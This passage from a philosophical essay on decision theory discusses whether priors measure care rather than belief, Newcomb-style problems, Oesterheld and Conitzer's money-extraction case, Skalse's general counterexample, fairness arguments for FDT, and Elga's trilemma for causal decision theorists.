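If there were only one world, we could test the Heretic's weights by seeing how often "up" occurred in a long run of measurements. In the many-worlds picture, every sequence of results occurs in some branch, so the frequencies don't favor anyone's weights. Greaves could still appeal to her argument about evidence, but Price raises two difficulties for it. First, an observer who sees "up" and accepts the many-worlds picture should conclude that another observer has seen "down". He was already certain of this whole outcome, whatever the weights, so it can't support one set of weights over another. Second, the argument starts with bets at prices set by a caring measure, so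 it can't help someone who doubts that any caring measure is correct.

Greaves regards the first line of thought as absurd, because it would allow almost any result to confirm the many-worlds interpretation. Price agrees, but thinks the problem may lie in the interpretation itself. His position on the second difficulty is stronger, because a bookmaker can show only that someone's weights are inconsistent with her updating, and the Heretic's can be consistent.

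These objections are a bigger problem for Greaves than they would be for Dai. She needs the Born weights to be correct, because otherwise experiments wouldn't support the theory, whereas Dai expected the weights to be arbitrary all along. But he would then have to say that the Heretic simply cares about different branches and isn't making a mistake about physics.

### Weights that outlast the evidence

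Dai's second reason for the caring interpretation is that it suits updateless decision theory, on which the prior keeps its role after the agent has made an observation. In the counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying the predictor costs $100 if the coin lands heads and earns $10,000 if it lands tails. Let w be the agent's prior weight on tails. A UDT agent pays if

w × $10,000 > (1 − w) × $100

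which holds whenever w is above 1/101, or just under 1%. So an agent whose prior weight on tails was 50% pays, and one whose prior weight on tails was 0.5% refuses.

Both agents saw the coin land heads and have no doubt about it, so their different weights on tails can't be different beliefs about how it landed. It makes sense to say instead that one of them cares more about what happens in the world where it landed tails. Each agent could also be sticking to the policy that her earlier beliefs favored, but that doesn't explain why beliefs she has given up should still guide her.

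A UDT agent needs her observations to know which part of her policy to carry out. In a discussion of his later post *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi gives the example of a policy where you get a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons and don't get one otherwise. This could be the best policy for someone who cares about worlds with dragons and worlds without them. When she sees no dragons, she doesn't get a sword, but she still cares about the dragon worlds as much as before.

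This also explains why conditionalization works so well in ordinary life. A commenter on Dai's post asked what certainty measures for an altruist who has seen a coin land tails but still cares about worlds where it landed heads. One suggestion in the comments was that a probability combines how much she cares about a world with how much she can influence it. Once she has seen tails, she normally can't affect the heads worlds, so she can ignore them when she makes decisions. The counterfactual mugging is unusual because the predictor gives her influence over a world that she knows she isn't in.

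*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* models each possible world as an infinite string of digits and weights the strings by the universal prior. It also gives a special place in UDT to expected values calculated before any observation. If the weights measure how much an agent cares about each world, the choice of universal computer, which the invariance theorem leaves open, becomes a choice about which worlds to care about.

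### Wishful thinking

If weights are a matter of preference, people could choose whichever ones they find pleasant. A commenter raised this objection with Dai, asking whether the difference between a creationist and an atheist would then be a matter of taste. The commenter found worlds with a god more pleasant, and noted that in the worlds described by science, horrible things could happen to him, such as being killed. He asked why he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything works out.

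Dai replied that thinking something doesn't make it so. Choosing the weights is a matter for moral philosophy, like choosing a utility function, but once an agent has both, it isn't up to her which decisions serve them best. The commenter probably doesn't care only about worlds that suit him, and he has no more reason to start doing so than to rewrite his utility function to give everything infinite utility.

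The commenter wasn't satisfied. He asked why he should spend energy on worlds that are hard to improve when there are infinitely many where he wins by default.

Part of the answer is that worlds where he will be happy whatever he does can't affect his decisions. Suppose he gives 99% of his weight to such a world and 1% to an ordinary world where it may rain. Taking an umbrella makes no difference in the first world, so his choice depends only on the second. Wishful weights change his behavior only if they favor worlds where a foolish act pays off. For example, a $1 lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning $500,000 is normally worth 50 cents on average. If he gave half his weight to worlds where his ticket wins, he would value it at $250,000 and might spend all his savings on tickets.

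In Dai's best example, someone gives you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real and that you have to decide which ones to care about. Would you put all your money into lottery tickets, or carry on much as before? If you would carry on, you already care more about worlds with simple, regular laws. Dai thinks wishful thinking comes from how people's brains evolved rather than from their priors, because those brains reward people for expecting good things even when the expectation comes from bad reasoning.

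The commenter agreed that this was a good point. It explains why someone could accept the caring interpretation without becoming reckless. But it appeals to what people already care about, so it gives no reason to criticize someone whose weights really do favor worlds where her ticket wins. The commenter used to think that he should favor simple worlds because doing so works, and that it works because the one real world is simple. If all the worlds are real, favoring simple ones works in some and fails in others. The ticket holder can admit that she will be poor in nearly every world and say that she doesn't care about the worlds where she is poor.

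### Matolcsi's weights

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi goes further than Dai and tries to say what his own weights are. He denies that there is an objective morality, and treats deciding which worlds to care about as part of working out his values. He rejects Scott Garrabrant's proposal to care about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. Matolcsi is a mathematician by training and likes simplicity, but he assigns only about 0.1% of his care by it. He assigns the rest by other qualities, such as how dramatic or beautiful a world is, or how good or bad it already is.

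He nevertheless behaves almost exactly like someone who believes in ordinary physics. Everything he has seen fits a world with simple laws, in which objects fall at the same rate and there are no dragons. If he cares about the most dramatic worlds, he has to ask how a person with his observations could affect them. He can imagine ways, such as a god in a dramatic world recruiting helpers from dull ones, but none seems likely. He therefore multiplies his weight on the other worlds by 0.1% and then by 1/4, which leaves about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% for simple worlds. About 80% of his influence on what he cares about then comes from the simple worlds. Since he also has little idea how to help the others, he eventually raises that estimate to 99%.

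He says the numbers are more or less made up. The arithmetic is the same as in conditionalization, with care in place of a prior and influence in place of likelihood. As with Ida and Joel, nobody could distinguish his choices from those of a person who is 99% confident in ordinary physics.

Treating the weights as his own also lets Matolcsi refuse conclusions he dislikes. Under a strict simplicity weighting, a civilization could make itself more important by building the largest obelisk in the universe, because "the place with the largest obelisk" is a short description of where it lives. Matolcsi says he just doesn't care about obelisks. Someone who thought the weights measured how real each place is couldn't dismiss the problem so easily.

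This freedom can also be a weakness. Matolcsi discusses two equally appealing theories, each implying a million real worlds. On the first, every world can support life, and on the second, only one can. Many people think a theory should get more probability in proportion to its number of inhabited worlds, which leaves the second with a probability of about one in a million. Matolcsi finds that too harsh. He decides to care separately about the average quality of life in inhabited worlds, picks some weights and gets 8.3% for the second theory, which sounds about right to him. He worries that he could choose weights to get the answer he wanted on any puzzle. He wants to know whether other people who use his framework reach the same conclusions on new puzzles.

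### Mistakes about value

If a prior measures how much an agent cares about different worlds, then calling a grue believer's prior mistaken means that she cares too much about worlds where emeralds found from 2050 onward are blue. That would be a mistake about value, if such mistakes exist. Dai thinks moral philosophy has arguments about what people should prefer, but that they are much weaker than the arguments about rationality.

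On the first two of the six alternatives, the facts about what everyone should value could include facts about which worlds deserve more care. Matolcsi seems closer to the relativist alternative, on which people can go wrong only in working out their own values. He thinks some ways of settling his values are better than others, and he expects his present weights to be a rough guess at what he would choose after long reflection. He could tell his friend that, after careful thought, the friend wouldn't choose to give half his weight to worlds with Bigfoot in the next room. But if the friend had thought carefully and still chose it, Matolcsi would have no further objection.

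The caring interpretation is therefore a problem for people who believe in facts about rationality but not in facts about value. They can still believe in facts about how to update or which decision theory to use, but not in a fact about the correct prior, because that would be a fact about what to care about.

They can avoid the difficulty by rejecting the interpretation. The example of Ida and Joel doesn't force anyone to accept it, because the same arithmetic lets us describe either Ida's belief as care or Joel's care as belief. Treating all priors as care also has a drawback. Ruth and Omar thought they disagreed about whether a coin was fair. On the caring interpretation, they don't disagree about the coin. Ruth just cares more than Omar does about worlds in which it is fair, and it is hard to see why she would.

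## Whether results can show which decision theory is right

Even someone who thinks that no prior is correct can believe that one decision theory is. An obvious way to find it is to see which theory leaves people better off. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. This follows from the predictor's accuracy, so nobody has to run the experiment to know it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that the argument from these winnings is the only one for one-boxing that Arif Ahmed discusses at any length in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

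Causal decision theorists accept the figures. What they reject is the step from "one-boxers foreseeably end up richer" to "taking one box is rational".

### Whether one-boxers had better options

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers on behalf of people who take both boxes. He says they never had a choice about having a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". James Joyce later replied similarly that a two-boxer makes the best of a situation she can no longer change.

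Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers face a predictor who is right about 99 people in each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets nothing | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxers' average is far higher. But among the people whose opaque box was full, the two-boxer got $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and the same is true among the people whose box was empty. A causal theorist thinks we should compare people who had the same amount of money in front of them. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) develops a causal theory along these lines, on which a person shows her rationality by how much wealth she creates in the long run, not by how much she has.

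Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people do worse in the problem because they take two boxes, not because they are rational. Anyone who predictably takes one box will find it full.

Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers could be in the two-boxers' position. He imagined a predictor who announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. Suppose that choice is taking both boxes. Then taking both boxes is excellent evidence that the million is there, which makes it the rational choice by EDT's standard and contradicts the supposition. The same contradiction follows if the irrational choice is taking one box. If the choices are equally good according to EDT, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. But then taking both boxes is $1,000 better, so the choices aren't equally good. The predictor therefore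 can't do what she announced.

Lewis concluded that the dispute is a standoff. EDT recommends the choice whose takers can expect the most money. If we judge theories by that standard, EDT is bound to pass, as long as people's expectations are accurate. The argument from results therefore assumes the standard that causal theorists reject. Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, also holds that this argument doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

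### A causal theorist who pays to lose

In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist never loses money that she could simply have kept. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which she does, which would make her reply harder to give.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do, and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the $3, so he can expect to lose 25 cents:

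0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Under EDT and FDT, he should therefore buy nothing, while under CDT he should buy a box. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities, before he takes his own choice into account, that the seller expected him to buy the first box, the second box or neither, respectively. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with probability at least ½. Under CDT, the expected gain from buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = 50 cents.

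Once he has paid, even he agrees that the box is probably empty. He also can't reply that he made the best of his situation. When the seller correctly predicts that he will buy the first box, the first box is empty and the second is full. Buying the second would have earned him $2 and declining would have cost nothing, so he made the only choice that lost money.

The buyer might object that 25 cents is an *expected* loss, and that the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a second offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he can, and on Monday he predicts his own behavior as he would a stranger's, so he expects to lose 25 cents. He pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his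 money by refusing both offers.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several answers a causal theorist might give, including that nobody could predict him well enough. But the seller doesn't need 75% accuracy. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then values one of them at $1.05 or more, while the box he buys is worth 94.5 cents on average. People are usually predictable enough for this. One online rock-paper-scissors program reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

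Tossing a coin to choose the box would make the buyer unpredictable, but CDT never requires it. At most, he is indifferent between tossing a coin and picking a box directly. If the seller can see whether he tosses a coin and empties both boxes when he does, then under CDT he should not toss one.

He might also say that the two-day case only shows that his perspective changes over time. CDT's advice also changes in Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist would commit to taking one box, but only while she can still affect the prediction. EDT's advice changes similarly when both boxes are transparent and the agent sees their contents. In the two-day case, though, the seller has made her prediction before Monday, and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that would explain the change.

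The remaining answers revise CDT. One revision permits a choice only if it still looks best once the agent knows she will make it, and none of the buyer's three options passes. If he knows he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will decline, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one. Another revision has him follow on Tuesday the policy he would have committed to on Monday. This saves him the 20 cents, but in the original case, where he makes only one decision, he still buys a box. This revision can also make a trivial decision important. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the policy he would have chosen at his first decision, he takes one box, but only because he had the peppermint decision to make before the scan.

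A more promising revision replaces the buyer's single set of probabilities with several. On one set the first box is probably empty, and on another the second box is probably empty. He judges each option by the set on which it does worst, so each box looks like a bad purchase and he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because doing so is $1,000 better on every set.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is much better evidence against the theory than Newcomb's problem, since the buyer could have avoided the loss and CDT itself predicts that he will regret buying. But the revision with several sets of probabilities shows that the case doesn't support taking one box, since a person could give up orthodox CDT because of it and still take both boxes.

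### Skalse's two boxes

If one decision theory did at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, nobody would have to decide how much each problem matters. Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no theory can do this.

Let X be any decision theory that always permits at least one option. An agent can take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Before filling the boxes, someone worked out which options X permits in this problem. They left the opaque box empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise put $2,000 in it. The agent knows all this.

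| What X permits | Opaque box | What followers of X get | What a suitable rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | Nothing | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000 |

If X permits either box, a follower who takes the transparent one does as well as the rival, but X also permits her to take the other box and do worse. So whichever choices X permits, some rival does at least as well and can do better.

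Adding an exception for this problem to X creates a new theory, and Skalse can build another pair of boxes around what that theory permits. The same construction also produces a problem for the rival, so nobody can use it to rank the theories.

The causal theorist usually replies that two-boxers do worse in Newcomb's problem because they tend to face an empty opaque box, while one-boxers tend to face a full one. She can't give that reply here, because the opaque box contains the same amount whoever chooses. The person filling the boxes only has to work out what X permits, rather than predict the agent, and nobody could follow X if working that out were impossible.

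The construction also applies to priors. What a theory recommends may depend on the agent's prior, so Skalse puts $2,000 in the opaque box only if the theory forbids agents with that prior to take it. If Ruth follows a theory that forbids someone with her prior to take the opaque box, the box is full and she leaves with $1,000. A rival who takes the opaque box leaves with $2,000. So no combination of a prior and a decision theory does at least as well as every alternative in every such problem. Putnam used a similar construction to argue against computable priors.

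One of the three responses Skalse considers is that the problem is unfair, but it is hard to say what makes it unfair. Everyone can make a winning choice, and the payoff depends only on which box a person takes, not on the theory that led her to take it. Someone could set up the boxes without knowing who would choose between them.

Another response is that followers of X and its rival face different problems. The boxes are physically the same and the two agents see the same things, but if they know which theories they follow, they expect to make different choices. We could say that two people face the same problem only if they assign the same probability to every proposition. That would rule out the comparison that counts against X, but it would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer and a two-boxer who know their own theories can predict their own choices and infer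 what is probably in the opaque box, so they also have different beliefs when they choose. Anyone who defends FDT this way therefore loses much of the argument from results that was supposed to support it.

The last response is that X may be right even though its rival earns more. Suppose X permits only the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000, and they would have got nothing if X had permitted only the opaque box, so X seems to give the better advice. But someone who follows the rival theory and takes $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either, so what is rational would depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that followers of the two theories face different problems. The response also isn't neutral, because it depends on what would have happened if X had given different advice, which is the kind of comparison FDT uses to evaluate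 options. A causal theorist who has worked out that the opaque box contains $2,000 would say that a person who leaves it behind is making a mistake.

Skalse's result supports Wei Dai's claim that no decision theory does better than every other in every situation, but, as with poker, that doesn't show that no theory is correct. The result also doesn't weaken Oesterheld and Conitzer's case much, because they object only to paying for an avoidable loss and don't expect a theory to get the highest possible payoff in every situation.

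### Whether "fair" problems favor FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one can rig a problem against any theory. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor rewards people who follow that rule and punishes everyone else, its followers will do best, but their success is no evidence about how one should choose. They consider such a problem unfair because it rewards people for *how* they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to *what* they will decide.

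They define fair problems as those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the problem at hand. They claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT across such problems.

Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behavior. If it does so whenever the behavior is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent no longer controls. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. He knows of no independent test of fairness such that FDT always comes out ahead in the problems that pass it.

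The same difficulty arises if we use the definition to exclude Skalse's problem. It seems reasonable to call the comparison unfair because the rival's payoff depends on what X permits, which isn't part of the rival's own behavior. But a causal theorist can say just as reasonably that a two-boxer's payoff depends on a prediction, which isn't part of her behavior either.

William MacAskill makes a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He thinks success in a class of problems is weak evidence if nobody can define the class or say why it matters. He adds that claiming a theory does best in the standard cases begs the question. Defenders of CDT say that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and defenders of EDT say that not smoking has the higher expected utility in the smoking lesion problem. The theories disagree about what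 expected utility is, so it can't be a neutral measure of which one does best.

Abram Demski, a researcher who defends theories of this family, answers in a comment that the measure should be expected utility according to the prior for the problem. This makes the claim precise for UDT, which chooses the policy that scores best by that measure. MacAskill objects that if he once thought he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and learned that he prefers hummus, his prior would still favor avocado. Demski replies that the prior is used to rate policies. "Eat whichever one you turn out to like" scores better than "eat avocado whatever happens", so UDT recommends hummus.

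Demski's reply deals with the sandwiches, but a causal theorist can still ask why a person should judge her choice by the prior she had before learning what she now knows. UDT is bound to do well when we measure results by the standard it uses to choose. EDT had the same advantage when Lewis compared the average winnings of people who make each choice.

### Three meanings of "performs better"

Schwarz's blackmail example shows that two accurate comparisons can favor different decision theories, depending on whom we count. A blackmailer who predicts people very well threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin someone unless she pays $1. A causal theorist pays, but an FDT agent refuses, because people who predictably refuse seldom get blackmailed. Among people already facing the threat, those who pay do far better. If we also count everyone the blackmailer left alone, FDT agents may do better.

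*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a LessWrong post, lists eight things we might mean by saying that one theory performs better than another. Among them are these three comparisons:

- *Actual people.* Do people who in fact make the choices a theory favors end up better off than people who don't?
- *A miracle at the moment of choice.* If a miracle overrode a person's brain just as she was choosing, would she do better if it made her choose as the theory says?
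- *A miracle when the agent is made.* If a miracle changed how a person's mind was built in the first place, would she do better if it made her the kind of person who chooses as the theory says?

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* says the comparison of actual people favors EDT and the miracle at the moment of choice favors CDT. It doesn't say which theory the miracle at the agent's creation favors, but we can work that out from Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion.

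| Comparison | Better in Newcomb's problem | Better in the smoking lesion problem | Theory that recommends both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual people | One box | Not smoking | EDT |
| Miracle at the moment of choice | Both boxes | Smoking | CDT |
| Miracle when the agent is made | One box | Smoking | FDT |

Actual smokers do worse than nonsmokers because more of them have the lesion. A last-minute miracle comes too late to change the prediction or the lesion, so taking both boxes and smoking each bring a small gain at no cost. If the miracle happens when the agent is made, the predictor later examines a mind that is going to take one box, and fills the box. But making someone the kind of person who chooses to smoke doesn't give her a lesion. (This assumes that the predictor examines her own mind. If he had based his prediction only on her parents, changing her mind wouldn't fill the box, and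 taking both boxes would be better again.)

Which procedure does best can also depend on how many people a miracle changes. In a prisoner's dilemma Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, an agent and her psychological twin each choose whether to cooperate. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Ben Garfinkel points out in *Realism and Rationality* that the best procedure in a prisoner's dilemma depends on which alternative we imagine. If only one twin had been born with a different procedure, she would get $1,000 more by defecting, whatever her sister did. If both had been born with a different procedure, each would get $999,000 more if it made them cooperate than if it made them defect.

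*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there probably isn't a fact about which decision theory is best, because once we specify the comparison, we can work out which theory wins and there is nothing left to dispute. The post compares the question to asking which programming language is best.

The examples don't establish that conclusion. "Healthy" can also mean several things, such as living long or being free of pain, and a doctor may still be right that one of them matters more in a particular case. A realist could likewise hold that only one of the three comparisons bears on what a person ought to do. But she can't learn which one from the results, because each comparison produces different results.

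### A criterion of rightness and a procedure for choosing

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse criteria of rightness, which say what makes a choice rational, with decision procedures, which are methods people use to choose. In his chess example, checkmate is the standard for judging who won, but a player who thought about nothing else would play badly. She does better to follow advice such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, the best decision procedure by some criterion may never mention that criterion.

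Most philosophers discuss CDT as a criterion. By that criterion, it can be rational to adopt a procedure that takes one box, which is why a causal theorist would bind herself to taking one box before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she would turn down a similar offer to bind herself not to smoke, since that wouldn't lower her chance of having the lesion. Garfinkel adds that a causal theorist wouldn't recommend programming an AI system to always choose as CDT says in a world full of Newcomb problems. Defenders of CDT and EDT agree about how much money each kind of system would earn.

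So showing that one-boxing procedures earn more doesn't by itself refute CDT, because CDT already recommends adopting such a procedure if you can do so before the prediction is made.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since its followers get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if we had to hide the correct theory from the people we love. MacAskill replies that the theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. In ordinary life he wouldn't want her to follow any of the three theories, because the calculations would take years and rules of thumb work better.

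He suggests judging acts and character separately, both by CDT. A causal theorist can then say that defecting against a twin is the right act, and that it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates if others can tell which sort she is.

A defender of FDT can propose that an act is rational if the best procedure would produce it, much as some moral philosophers hold that an act is right if the best set of rules requires it. This view is a rival to CDT because it implies that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is itself rational, even after the predictor has gone. The two sides may then agree about every payoff and about which procedures are worth adopting, and disagree only about whether a good procedure makes the acts it produces rational.

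### Which worlds to count

Even if we settled on a way of comparing people, we would still have to decide which worlds to compare them in. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Dai says that "tends to win" isn't well defined, because the same policy may always win in some worlds and always lose in others. To say who wins overall, we need to give the worlds weights, and he thinks which weights are right may be a normative fact.

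For example, suppose an agent can't tell which of two perfect predictors she is facing. The usual one puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expects the agent to take one box. The other puts it there if she expects the agent to take both. Let w be the weight on worlds with the usual predictor. The average payoffs of the two policies are

- one box: w × $1,000,000
- both boxes: w × $1,000 + (1 − w) × $1,001,000

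The policy of taking one box does better on average only if w, the weight given to worlds with the usual predictor, is above 0.5005. Someone who says that one-boxers tend to win is assuming that w is above that threshold.

An agent might find evidence about which kind of predictor is common, but the weight she gives each kind will still depend on her prior. If the weights are a caring measure, which policy does best depends partly on what she cares about.

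Judging a decision by its average result is itself a choice. Garfinkel imagines paying one point for a ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning a billion and one points. Buying it brings a tiny gain on average, but almost everyone who buys one loses their point. Coherence doesn't settle whether to buy it, because a coherent agent may be cautious and maximize, say, the average of the square root of her points.

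Results could still be enough to reject some theories. If a theory told people to burn $100 every morning, its followers would do worse on all three comparisons in the table, unless we gave a lot of weight to worlds where someone rewards burning money. But CDT, EDT and FDT each come out ahead on one of those comparisons, so anyone who thinks one comparison is the right one needs a reason that doesn't come from the results.

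## Facts about rational choice beyond results

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, think that results offer little guidance about beliefs or decisions. They argue that any precise definition of "winning" either counts a very wide range of beliefs and decisions as rational or sets a goal that, without substantive assumptions, has nothing to do with what the agent ultimately wants. For example, the advice to avoid options that are certain to be worse than some alternative rules out very little, and even people who refuse to assign exact probabilities can follow it.

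Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people also need principles that aren't justified by their performance. Their examples for beliefs are the principle of indifference and Occam's razor, which favors simpler hypotheses. Which principles would play the same role for choices?

### Judgments about cases

Philosophers usually start from judgments about particular cases and general principles that seem plausible. When a judgment conflicts with a principle, they give up whichever seems less secure and continue until everything fits together. They call the result reflective equilibrium.

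Most people think it makes sense to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, for instance, and many philosophers count this against EDT. The Psychopath Button case counts against CDT in the same way. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he cares much more about staying alive. He is almost certain that he isn't a psychopath, but quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it wouldn't make him a psychopath, so CDT recommends pressing it, but most people think he shouldn't.

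DiGiovanni (2026) objects to this method in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. He imagines a friend who spent the weekend playing a dice game at a casino. The friend found the rules too complicated to work out the odds, but it seemed obvious to him that he should play, so he concluded that he must be likely to win. The friend has this backwards, because he should have used the probabilities to decide whether to play. DiGiovanni thinks philosophers do something similar when they choose a decision theory because it gives the verdicts they already favored. The verdict that Paul shouldn't press the button is a claim that he has decisive reasons not to press it. If he has those reasons, they justify the verdict, and the strength of anyone's feeling about it adds no further support.

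DiGiovanni still uses verdicts to find candidate reasons. The judgment about smoking seems to rest on the thought that people shouldn't choose an act just because it would be good news. The judgment that an agent should cooperate with her psychological twin rests on the thought that the twin is certain to do whatever she does. But cooperating for that reason looks a lot like choosing an act because it would be good news. The two judgments felt equally secure, and we see that they may conflict only when we compare the reasons behind them. FDT removes the conflict by treating the agent as an algorithm that runs in both twins. DiGiovanni thinks we should first work out whether a person is an algorithm, then accept whatever follows about twins.

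A strong intuitive verdict may be a sign of good reasons that nobody has put into words. A chess master's hunches deserve this kind of trust because thousands of games have tested them. DiGiovanni replies that people have had hardly any comparable feedback about hidden reasons in decision theory, where finding a reason may take years.

That seems right, but intuitions about reasons don't seem to be in a better position, since nobody has tested those either. DiGiovanni says that they don't need testing, because someone who finds an arbitrary choice of probabilities unacceptable is expressing a norm rather than predicting anything. A realist can't easily accept this. If there is a fact about whether good news is a reason to act, then an intuition about it can be wrong, and we can ask how often such intuitions are wrong.

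A commenter on the post worries that reflective equilibrium implies anti-realism, because people start with different intuitions and may end up with different theories. It does if being in equilibrium *makes* a theory correct. But if reflective equilibrium is only a way of looking for the facts, disagreement just means that some people haven't found them. DiGiovanni's method has the same problem, since people also differ about which reasons they find compelling.

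### Elga's confession

Principles can conflict with one another as well as with verdicts. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that three claims many causal theorists would like to accept can't all be true.

Suppose Vera is more than 50% confident in D, the hypothesis that certain deterministic laws govern the universe without exception. Under such laws, the complete state of the world at one time determines everything that happens at every other time. Someone asks Vera whether D is true. She can raise her hand for yes or keep it down for no, and she cares only about giving the right answer. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

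Now suppose Vera has the same options and opinions but wants something different. Let H be the proposition that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state from which the laws in D would lead to her raising her hand now. Vera very much wants H to be true, and she also slightly prefers to keep her hand down. Nothing she does can affect the state of the world in 1900, and whether or not H is true, she is a little better off keeping her hand down. So she should keep it down, for the same reason a causal theorist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

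Elga's remaining claim, the third, is that some *suppositional* decision theory gives the right advice in both of Vera's cases. Elga calls a theory suppositional if it values an option by averaging over the ways things could go if the agent took it, weighted by her probabilities on the supposition that she takes it. EDT and the standard versions of CDT both have this form. They differ only in whether supposing the act can change her opinions about things it doesn't influence.

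To see the conflict, write Vera's probabilities on each supposition as follows.

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because, if D is true, the state of the world in 1900 settled what she does with her hand.

In the first case, raising her hand gives the right answer with probability a, and keeping it down gives the right answer with probability d + f. For the theory to recommend raising it, a must be greater than d + f. In the second case, H has a probability of a + b on the supposition that she raises her hand, and d on the supposition that she doesn't. The theory has to recommend keeping her hand down however much she wants H to be true and however little she minds raising her hand, so a + b can't be greater than d. Putting these together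 gives

a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a

which is impossible. The philosopher Arif Ahmed had already shown that several versions of CDT fail in cases like these. Elga's proof also covers suppositional theories that nobody has thought of yet.

Defenders of EDT can give up the verdict about 1900, because they already reject the argument for taking both boxes. Causal theorists have to give up something they find attractive. Some might say that Vera does influence the laws, because laws of nature only summarize what happens, including what she does. Others might say that if she had acted differently, the past would have been different, and that a strange verdict is tolerable for someone with such strange desires. Joyce doubts that cases like the second are genuine Newcomb problems.

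They could also look for a theory that isn't suppositional. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory gives both verdicts, but it faces apparent counterexamples. Elga reports that Adam Bales hopes for a better theory that gives both, and warns that finding one might require substantial changes to the existing accounts. One idea is that Vera should hold the laws fixed in the first case and the past fixed in the second. A defender of this idea would have to say what she should hold fixed in a decision that combines the two.

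Elga thinks there are viable ways to reject each of the three claims and doesn't choose among them, though as a causal decision theorist he wishes he didn't have to reject any of them. His result shows that at least one claim that seemed nearly undeniable to him is false, which should make us less confident in whatever else seems undeniable. Some decision theory could still be correct, since one of the three claims can be false while the other two are true.

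### Caution about value

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, uses the following example to compare two views about risk. Rita has a sticker, which she can keep or trade for a coin toss that wins her a mug on heads and nothing on tails. The mug is worth 96 to her, the sticker is worth 32, and getting nothing is worth 0. The average value of the toss is 48, so someone who maximizes expected value trades the sticker.

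These numbers measure how good the outcomes are for Rita. If they were amounts of money, everyone would agree that she could reasonably refuse, because a second $32 might be worth less to her than the first. People disagree about whether she can reasonably be cautious about value itself.

The standard axioms don't settle this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that they require only that Rita choose as though she were maximizing the expectation of *some* function of the outcomes. That function could be the square root of their value, as a comment on *Realism and Rationality* notes. The toss then scores ½ × √96, or about 4.9, and the sticker scores √32, or about 5.7, so Rita satisfies every axiom by keeping the sticker.

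If we count the square roots as Rita's real utilities, she is maximizing expected utility, but so is everyone who satisfies the axioms. Telling her to maximize expected utility in this sense gives her no advice about the sticker.

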